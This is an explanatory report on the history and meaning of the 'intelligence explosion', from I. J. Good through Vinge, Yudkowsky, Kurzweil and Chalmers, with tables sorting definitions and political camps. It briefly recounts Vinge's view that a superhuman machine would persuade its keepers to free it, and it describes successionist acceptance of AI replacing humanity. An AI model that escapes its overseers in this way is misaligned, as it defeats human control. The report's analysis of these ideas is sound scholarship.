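# The intelligence explosion: what the term means and which political and technological movements invoke it

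## What does "intelligence explosion" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway acceleration in the progress of artificial intelligence (AI). It would start once AI systems were good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, because the better systems would also be better researchers and could build their own successors sooner. The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea around 1960. It is now a matter of public policy. In September 2026, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues urged governments to prepare for one. Their group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern AI research, along with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Both people who want AI to advance as fast as possible and people who want to halt it appeal to the idea, while others attack it as a myth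 that serves the companies selling AI.

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Other researchers use the term for something far more extreme, so two people who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely may be thinking of different events.

### Good's argument

Good worked as a codebreaker beside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and used some of the first electronic computers there. According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, IBM asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network (a system that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simulated nerve cells). His interest in neural networks led to the essay that made the phrase famous.

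*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than any human engineer could, and those machines could design still better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, according to the paper, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

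By definition, the machine beats every human at every intellectual task, so it also beats engineers at engineering. The only remaining doubt is whether machine design is entirely intellectual work. In 1965 a sceptic could have pointed to soldering, testing and the supply of parts. This objection is weaker for a modern AI system, which is mostly software. Once someone has worked out the design and the training method, a data centre can do the rest, though the chips still come from factories.

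Good also needed a reason to think that anyone would build the first ultraintelligent machine. A contemporary had objected that a machine with ordinary human intelligence would be pointless, since people are cheaper to make. Good replied that whoever could build that machine could probably reach ultraintelligence for about double the cost. An earlier version, in Good (1962), goes from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further percentage of the cost, to "the baby Newton and better". The builders would teach this machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Both versions assume, without any measurement, that going from an average mind to a brilliant one is a small step compared with reaching an average mind.

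Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably", because the fact that a machine *could* design a better one doesn't tell us how much better the new machine would be, or how soon it would arrive. Suppose the second machine improves on the first by 10 points on some scale of ability, the third adds 5, the fourth 2.5, and so on. The machines would keep improving for ever, but the total gain would never exceed 20 points. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input to research runs short. Good's reasoning shows that an explosion is possible, but whether one happens depends on quantities for which he had no estimates.

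Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his forecast but not against his conditional argument.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later quotations drop this condition. On his account, the explosion happens whether or not the machine is docile, but people can benefit from the results only if it is. As Barrat points out, Good expected the method of control to come from the machine rather than from humans.

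### How people improve AI today

Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and this guess has proved more accurate than his prediction of when the machine would arrive. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks with billions or more adjustable numbers, which are set by training rather than by hand. A developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and code, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and slightly adjusts each number in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later, the network attempts tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A large training run can take three months or more.

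Compute refers both to the specialised chips that do these calculations and to the amount of calculation they can deliver. Developers use compute to train new models, run finished ones, and conduct experiments. More chips give better models, but so do better algorithms, meaning better training methods and network designs. Economists track progress in algorithms by measuring how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

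Data is a separate constraint. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. Developers increasingly train models on material and practice tasks that other models generate.

To test a new idea, an AI researcher trains one small model with it and another without it, compares the two, and then has to judge whether the gain will hold at a thousand times the size. The leading companies employ thousands of people to do this kind of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, monitoring training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next).

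AI can enter this process at many points. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, lists several: AI could design better chips, make the training of the next model cheaper or more effective, adjust its own internal numbers, or rewrite the software that surrounds it. These routes differ greatly in speed. A new chip design often has to wait years for manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use a better model in its own research almost at once. For that reason, much of the current debate concerns a software-driven explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code alone while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

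### Rival definitions

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the case where AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The idea comes from the mathematics of growth, where some curves steepen so fast that they become vertical at a definite date. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes a real machine will do this. People who use such models typically expect the curve to fit for a while, then stop fitting when some limit slows growth.

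Most of the economists' own analysis deals with a milder event they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. A software-driven explosion in the sense of Chan and colleagues requires this, as they say in a note, but it also requires more. Nobody would call it an explosion if the pace of progress rose by 5% a year without growth in those inputs, but it would be self-sustaining acceleration.

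A second term, recursive self-improvement, causes more confusion. It refers to a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, but sources differ on how much of the work AI must do. Ord uses the term broadly, for cases ranging from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes loops that fizzle out. Anthropic uses it for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". A month earlier, reporting on Anthropic's research agenda, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used it for AI that merely helps speed up AI research. Scientific American, covering the June document, wrote of successors built with "little human input".

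An imagined case, called "the sprint" here, shows how much these definitions differ. A company has a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips. Its AI systems do nine-tenths of the research, while people choose the questions and judge the results. The pace of progress climbs for eight months, and in that time the company makes as much progress as it would have made in four years at the old pace. Then its experiments need more computing power than its chips can provide, and the pace drops back.

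In another case, which we can call the fizzle, AI systems do all of the research, but good ideas have become so scarce that each new model brings a smaller improvement than the last.

| Definition | The sprint | The fizzle |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion: years of progress in months or less (Chan and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Explosion: infinite capabilities in finite time (Cunningham and colleagues) | No | No |
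| Self-sustaining acceleration (Cunningham and colleagues) | Yes, for eight months | No |
| Recursive self-improvement, inclusive sense (Ord) | Yes | Yes |
| Recursive self-improvement, full automation (Anthropic) | No | Yes |

The sprint would be among the most consequential events in the history of technology, but it fails Anthropic's test because people still pick the questions. The fizzle passes that test but adds little to the pace of AI progress. A company can therefore report a striking rise in the share of research that AI systems do without having shown much about how fast AI is improving.

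The definition of an explosion in terms of years and months is the more useful of the two. It describes something that could happen, and it captures the change people hope for or fear, which is too fast for institutions to follow. But "years of progress" needs a scale, and researchers do not agree on one. Two common choices are the length of task that a model can complete, which the evaluation group METR measures, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Cunningham and colleagues regard both as flawed. Chan and colleagues concede that an explosion is tricky to define precisely and leave that to future work.

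Many recent models of an intelligence explosion track the efficiency of AI software, so they describe growth in the number of digital workers a given stock of chips can run. Ord observes that this is a "labour explosion", and that there is still no model of machines becoming more intelligent. He thinks the efficiency version may serve as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on intelligence. The economists raise the possibility that AI might improve quickly at the narrow skills of improving AI while its broader usefulness lags, in which case an explosion inside the laboratory could have a delayed and weaker effect on the economy.

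### Neighbouring terms

The term "intelligence explosion" refers to how fast AI improves, not to a level of ability such as human-level AI or superintelligence. Older accounts closely link the explosion to these levels. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events that starts from human-level AI and leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Human-level AI now looks less like a fixed starting point. AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, so AI systems might automate it before they match people at most other jobs. An explosion could then begin while AI was still worse than an ordinary adult at many things.

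An intelligence explosion might lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. Superintelligence could also arrive through gradual progress over decades, without an explosion, and an explosion could reach its limits before producing it.

Rapid self-improvement in one skill is also not an intelligence explosion. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* draws a comparison with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing millions of games against itself, and within days surpassed earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. But AlphaGo Zero only became better at playing Go. Its gains would have fed back into the process only if it had become better at designing programs that learn Go.

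A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. An intelligence explosion is one reason a takeoff might be fast.

"Singularity" has two meanings. In mathematics, it is the point at which a quantity reaches infinity in finite time, and the economists' strict definition is based on this sense. In futurist writing, especially that of Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, it is a point beyond which nobody can foresee human affairs. Good never used the word, but he came close to the second meaning when he wrote of machines designed by machines: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the futurist singularity, thought a mathematical one unlikely.

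### From forecast to ideology

The idea of an intelligence explosion is primarily a forecast, which does not by itself imply any course of action. It becomes part of an ideology, meaning a set of beliefs that guides a group's actions, when people combine it with a judgement about whether the explosion would be good or bad and a demand to hasten, stop, steer, win or ignore it.

Good's forecast hardly changed in four decades, but his views on whether the explosion would be good and what people should do about it did. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that it might bring utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters. By 1965 he considered it desirable and urgent, and opened his essay with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In a short autobiography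 written for an award ceremony in 1998, Barrat reports, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He had also become resigned, because he thought international competition would keep people from preventing the machines from taking over.

Anyone who moves from the forecast to a value has to say whether people could control the resulting machines, who would own them, and whether a future without humans in charge could count as a success. Moving from that value to a demand takes a further argument about what is feasible and what rivals would do. Anthropic thinks an effective slowdown would likely be good, but that one which only lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. It therefore asks for an option for developers to slow down together, with verification, and meanwhile continues to build. In a June 2026 thread that Willison (2026) reproduced,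 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard instead opposed slowing recursive self-improvement. He wanted to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible", because he saw the danger in one laboratory holding the best model for itself.

Some features of this forecast make it unusually easy to build a movement around. It predicts a short time in which to act, so believers have a reason to act before the evidence is in. It also predicts a lead that may be decisive, so a government that doubts the forecast may still fear a rival who believes it. The forecast can also help fulfil itself, since a country or company that races because it expects an explosion puts money and chips into the research that might cause one. None of this shows whether the forecast is true. Measurements of AI progress can directly change only the first of the three answers, though they can affect the other two indirectly.

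The table below sorts the main camps by those answers. Each row describes a type, and many people fit two types or move between them.

| Camp | Will it happen? | Would it be good? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists, who want technological change sped up | Likely, or worth betting on | Yes | Hasten it |
| Successionists, who would accept AI replacing humanity as the leading intelligence | Likely | Yes, even if humans lose their place | Hasten it, or at least do not resist |
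| Advocates of a halt | Plausible, perhaps soon | No, probably catastrophic | Stop it |
| Advocates of steering, such as Chan and colleagues | Possible, on preliminary evidence | Great benefits and extreme risks | Watch it, constrain it, prepare |
| Companies that warn and build, such as Anthropic | Possible, and sooner than most institutions expect | Depends on control | Build, and seek a joint option to slow down |
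| Advocates of openness, such as Howard | Possible | Depends on how widely people share it | Open it up |
| National competitors | Likely enough to plan for | Good for whoever leads | Win it |
| Technical sceptics | Unlikely or distant | Not a pressing question | Ignore it and deal with present AI |
| Critics of the idea as ideology | A myth, or a sales pitch | The belief itself does harm | Expose it |

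## Where did the idea come from, and how did it become a cause?

Good's contemporaries had similar ideas. In 1966 Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote that programs with a genuine capacity to improve themselves would begin "a rapid evolutionary process", though he admitted that it was hard to say how close this threshold was. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes the passage beside one by the mathematician John von Neumann, also published in 1966, after his death. Von Neumann was writing about machines that build other machines. He thought that below a critical size each machine would build something simpler than itself and the line would degenerate, while above that size each could build something more complex and the process could become explosive. On this view, machines might help to build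 other machines for a long time before the process became explosive.

None of these men tried to recruit anyone. For roughly three decades the idea remained a remark in technical books and a theme in science fiction, though one researcher tried to quantify it.

### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff trained as a physicist and spent his career on the mathematics of learning from data. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) set out a series of milestones, from a general theory of problem solving to machines with many times the combined capacity of all computer scientists. One milestone was a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, which two well-known programs of the time, the General Problem Solver and Eurisko, had failed to do.

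To estimate the time between the later milestones, he wrote down two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human part counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Then:

- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* (spending adds scientists, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper)
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac* (the more scientists there are, the faster computing gets cheaper)

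Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that human scientists alone would double the computing power per dollar every four years, as he believed they were doing in 1985. Together the equations give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. The squared term represents the feedback loop, and it makes *c* reach infinity in finite time for any positive spending. With *R* at 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community, this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

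Solomonoff then estimated the cost. Hardware with the power of a human brain might cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. Someone who then spent $10 million a year would reach what he called the "infinity point" about 11 years later, around 2036. He thought hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely, but he did not expect a real infinity, noting that in science an infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid.

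The result depends mostly on the second equation, which generously assumes that ideas never become harder to find, so twice as many scientists always make computing improve twice as fast. Solomonoff saw part of the problem. He noted that prices had kept falling only because engineers kept inventing new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that for inventions not yet in sight "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". His feedback loop also relies on cheaper hardware, while today's debate is mostly about software. But Ord points out that recent economic models get explosive growth from the same mechanism, in which AI's own progress enlarges the research workforce.

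Solomonoff asked his readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. He advised people to have the machines explain each new technology, and said they would be foolish to use any they could not understand. He did not call for anyone to speed up or stop AI development.

### Vinge and the limits of foresight

Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name and a date. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

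He described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers might become conscious, large networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. The first three depended on better hardware, and he based his dates largely on the steady growth of computing power. He also described how his prediction could fail. If single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, the machines of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. In fact, computing power per dollar kept growing.

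Vinge called this event "the Singularity". He noted that von Neumann had already used the word "singularity" in a conversation about accelerating technology, but he thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress. For Vinge, the essential thing was the arrival of minds greater than ours, after which "our models must be discarded". He said science-fiction writers had felt this first. When they extrapolated technology carefully, they could not see past the arrival of such minds, because they could not imagine what those minds would do.

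Good had made a claim about how fast machines would improve. Vinge accepted it and added that people could not foresee what would happen once machines surpassed them. The second claim is hard to hold consistently, and he did not quite manage it. He was confident, for instance, that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually hit on "helpful advice" that set it free. That is a prediction about the period he had said people could not foresee. If people can foresee part of it, they can argue about what will happen and plan for it.

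Vinge did not believe that anyone could prevent the event. He argued that automation brings such military and economic advantages that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought people could still influence how it began, as a small push decides where an avalanche starts. He therefore favoured research that would strengthen humans along with machines, such as teams of people and computers at chess tournaments. He had hoped this would be safer, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure, because enhancing a few people might create a sinister elite, and human minds evolved through a long history of deadly competition. The essay set out no programme, and Vinge thought the outcome might be extinction or immortality, and perhaps too strange to count as good or evil.

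### The Extropians

The Extropians were the first to build a movement on such forecasts. They were a mostly American circle that formed around the philosopher Max More and *Extropy*, the magazine he co-founded in 1988. They were the most organised branch of early transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Their name referred to the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down.

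The early 1990s version of More's Extropian Principles listed five: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Self-transformation meant longer lives, sharper minds and perhaps, one day, copying a person's mind into a computer. Spontaneous order was the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for the order that arises from free exchange without a central plan, and most Extropians distrusted governments. *Extropianism*, an online overview, presents the movement as an answer to the "doomsayers" of the 1960s and 1970s, who expected a growing population to run out of food.

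Some members made the movement's principles part of their lives. One told its mailing list that she had done so with an older version, which she found easy to remember "and to chant". Yudkowsky (2000) replied to her message.

Superhuman machines suited this outlook. The argument about limits to growth assumes that human ingenuity is scarce, and an ultraintelligent machine would remove the scarcity. It might also end ageing within the lifetime of people then living, and building one seemed to need only inventors with computers, not a government programme. Still, the Extropians did not accept Good's argument uncritically. In a 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, More disputed the step that most people found easy, the immediate jump from human-level to superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* replied to him and to other participants, including the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher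 Nick Bostrom.

### Yudkowsky argues for speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, was a self-taught writer on AI and an active member of the Extropians' mailing list. His early politics came from home. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls growing up with the view that scientists and engineers were the good side and those who wanted to regulate them were the bad side. He saw anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits as looking for easy applause or a way to suppress it.

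Around the turn of the century, Yudkowsky set out to turn the forecast into a cause. Another transhumanist, Mark Plus, had coined the word "Singularitarian" for those who expected a singularity. According to the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, Yudkowsky asked him for ownership of the word, got it, and redefined it to involve activism. Under *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a Singularitarian is someone who acts to make the event more likely, and belief alone is not enough. The principles also ruled out a private Singularity by requiring Singularitarians to be willing to share whatever fate they expected for the rest of humanity.

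Yudkowsky's case for speed began with nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build things atom by atom, which he expected to lead to a short war across the whole planet. He argued that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. He preferred a superintelligence because it could at least have a conscience. Delay would also let more people die, he argued, since 150,000 die every day, and a ban would push the work towards rogue states and terrorists. He concluded that humanity's best chance was to create the Singularity "as fast as possible".

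He wrote that even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, they might still share the goal of creating one, since dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. He ranked this outcome far below a future in which people survived and flourished, but the passage is an early statement of what this report calls successionism.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out a plan for building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less capable than a human and redesigns itself until it is more capable. The target date was 2010, preferably 2005, so that the AI would arrive before nanotechnology. Volunteers would write the core software as open source, companies would build an industry on it, and Silicon Valley millionaires would pay for the final stage. Supporters were to resist AI regulation, evade it if resistance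 failed, and move the project to Australia or China if necessary. Yudkowsky and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to carry out the plan, but soon replaced open-source development with a private research team. Yudkowsky replied "This is not a cult" when a member of the mailing list joked that believers should call themselves "Eliezerarians".

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

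By April 2001 the Principles already described superintelligences that had no reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up into spare atoms. Yudkowsky had also begun work on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that would remain beneficial to people as it improved itself. He still favoured speed at that point, but in late 2002 he drew a different conclusion from the same danger.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising what they would have done if anyone had built them. He had been sure that a superintelligent machine would also be highly ethical. He now saw intelligence as a power to steer the world towards a goal, whatever that goal is. People would be glad to see only a very small fraction of possible goals achieved, he reasoned, so a builder who does not know how to aim for one of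 them should expect to fail. He compared the objection that nobody can be certain of failure to asking how anyone can be sure that a particular lottery ticket will lose.

His view of competition also changed. He had reasoned that if a careful project paused to work on safety, a careless one would overtake it. He came to think that comparing projects was beside the point, because even the best one might not be good enough to succeed, and he was "not being graded on a curve". He also reversed the burden of proof. He had treated ignorance of the risks as a reason to tolerate them, but he now held that nobody should step on a piece of ground before knowing that it contains no landmine.

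Shane Legg, an AI researcher, objected in the comments below the post. He wrote that anyone who tries to solve the safety problem without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things, and that solving it will probably take longer than building the first powerful AI. He concluded that a project that insists on safety first is unlikely to be first. Another reader replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. That is a fair answer to anyone who races for the sake of winning, but it doesn't resolve Legg's objection, because a careful project that finishes second won't have stopped a careless one from finishing first. Legg's point about needing a concrete design has held up rather well, since much safety research now consists of experiments on existing models.

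Both before and after 2002, Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to surpass human intelligence, probably quickly. At first this made him want to build one soon, because he trusted it to act morally. Once he lost that trust, the same expectation made him want proof of safety first. His opinion of technology in general changed much less. In 2008 he still cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year and caused at least 20,000. He also did not yet ask others to halt AI development. In 2002 he halted only his own, and he did not demand a worldwide ban until much later.

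### Kurzweil's curve and the three schools

By then, most people who knew of the Singularity had heard of it from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for reading machines and electronic keyboards. His bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that progress speeds up because each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next. When one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, another takes its place, so in his account progress follows a smooth exponential curve. Kurzweil extended that curve to predict human-level AI by 2029 and a Singularity in 2045, when people would have merged with their machines. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates.

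This is easy to confuse with an intelligence explosion because progress feeds on itself in both, but in an explosion the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every two years. After ten years it has doubled five times, to 32 times its starting value. Now suppose better AI also does the research, so that each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before: 2 years, then 1.6, then 1.28. The first five doublings take under seven years and the next five take little more than two. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds ten years, whereas steady doubling has no such limit. The two curves begin almost identically, so a steady exponential fitted to the early years would be badly wrong by the ninth. Solomonoff's essay contains both patterns. Prices fall much as Kurzweil describes until machines can do the research, and then a feedback loop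 begins.

In a September 2007 blog post for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), Yudkowsky cleared up the confusion by distinguishing three schools of thought, each with a modest claim and a strong one.

| School | Modest claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
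| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows rapidly | Good, Yudkowsky |

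The three schools' strong claims conflict, although their modest ones support one another. Someone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, has to deny both that the future is unpredictable and that the new minds will change the pace of progress. Vinge drew on all three schools in his essay, using the hardware trend to estimate a date, describing a runaway process, and arguing that nobody can predict what follows. The explosion school's strong claim also revives von Neumann's idea of a critical size, with the threshold at the point where each improvement leads to "more than one further improvement."

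The three schools have different implications for activism. If progress follows a smooth curve, the event will come roughly on schedule whoever does the work, and the sensible response is to prepare for it. If nobody can foresee anything beyond the event, any plan that depends on the outcome is hard to justify. If the explosion starts from one system, it matters a great deal how that system is designed and who builds it. This helps explain why the most determined activists, first for speed and later for caution, came from the third school.

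Yudkowsky also complained of a fourth meaning, in which the Singularity is simply a religion for nerds. Kurzweil's fame made the confusion worse. When he announced Singularity University, a training and business programme that began in 2009, the transhumanist Michael Anissimov protested that the public was treating three different ideas as one. Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reported his complaint and described Kurzweil's school as the easiest to attack, partly because of his "quasi-religious" style. The Singularity Institute sold its name to Singularity University at the end of 2012 and became MIRI early the next year.

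### Into universities and companies

By then academic philosophers had also taken up the idea. Bostrom had argued in the late 1990s, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, that superhuman AI was likely within the first third of the new century. He estimated the brain's computing power and asked when hardware would match it. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where researchers studied such questions. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), which drew on Yudkowsky's work, brought them to a wide public. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* lists two other academic statements of the case, a 2010 article by the philosopher David Chalmers and the 2012 chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon. Muehlhauser and Salamon worked for Yudkowsky's institute, so their chapter was the movement's own contribution to the academic literature.

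Computer scientists took up the idea more slowly. Yampolskiy, at the University of Louisville, studied self-improving software, classifying its types and examining its limits. One of his examples is a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. In 2015 he described truly recursive self-improvement as purely theoretical, with no working software known to exist.

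The companies came to the idea through some of the same people. In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build general AI. Peter Thiel, who had also given money to the Singularity Institute, was among the first investors. Kurzweil joined Google in 2012, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk, another early DeepMind investor, publicly recommended Bostrom's book that summer. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and several AI researchers founded OpenAI, partly because Musk and Altman did not want Google to be the only company able to build general AI.

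## How would the loop work, and what decides whether it accelerates?

Some years before anyone founded OpenAI, two writers tried to find the exact step on which Good's argument depends. One was David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sorts machines into three classes. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

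1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three premises are true, AI++ will be created unless something prevents it. Chalmers chose loose timescales, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. He also qualified every premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. A successful ban on AI research would therefore not prove the argument wrong.

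Chalmers's second premise depends on people building the first AI with an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Nor is simulating a brain neuron by neuron, because a better simulation is only a closer copy of the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. In 2010 Chalmers thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Today's systems all come from machine learning, so his second premise looks stronger now.

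The third premise, Good's step from a clever machine to a cleverer one, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its makers, it can then make a successor that is 10% more intelligent again, and so on up to AI++. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, since a hundred such steps might be enough. But it could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if each gain leads to a smaller one, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers thought this was perhaps the most promising place to attack the argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who commented on his paper in a journal's special issue concentrated on it.

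The thesis also needs a scale of intelligence, and an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one. Chalmers therefore offers a version that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It starts with an ability, such as programming, that helps to build systems with more of that ability. The ability could explode, and other abilities would increase with it to the extent that they are correlated with it. Better programmers might turn out to be better scientists, for example, without being any wiser.

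Even if all of this is right, it doesn't show that growth would accelerate. The paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides such claims into three parts: a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. Chalmers's three premises imply a lot of growth, but if every generation took five years and added 10%, the growth rate would never change. To get the speed, he also assumes that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

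### The return on a gain in intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the proportionality thesis into a question about investment, asking how large a further gain in ability an AI gets when it puts an earlier gain back into research.

He began with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the level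 would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on *k*, and this matters for AI too.

Yudkowsky sorted the positions in the debate by the value of *k* they imply. A value below 1 implies a "fizzle", in which most hard problems need exponentially more computing for each further step of performance, and millions of copies of von Neumann would achieve little more than one. A value slightly above 1 implies a "combustion", a view he attributed to Robin Hanson. On this view, the world economy already reinvests its discoveries, AI would gradually take over more of the work, and economic growth would rise until output took between a month and a year to double. A value well above 1, with quick returns, implies an explosion. Yudkowsky favoured this view, partly because evolution did not need ten times as long to get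 from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better minds do not become exponentially harder to produce. He admitted that this was a great oversimplification. Natural selection is also a poor guide to what engineers can do.

A dispute about evidence lay behind these positions. Hanson preferred the "outside view", which means predicting from the record of similar events and distrusting detailed stories about the case at hand. He counted perhaps four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he expected the next jump to bring a doubling time of a week to a month. He complained that Yudkowsky's concepts were untested on anything familiar.

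Yudkowsky answered that a trend is only as stable as its causes. He had once asked Kurzweil why Kurzweil's chart of computing power kept to the same trend even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky disagreed, because human engineers had produced the trend and he thought faster engineers should make it steeper. The economist Robert Lucas had made a similar point in 1976, after a change in central bank policy shifted the familiar trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

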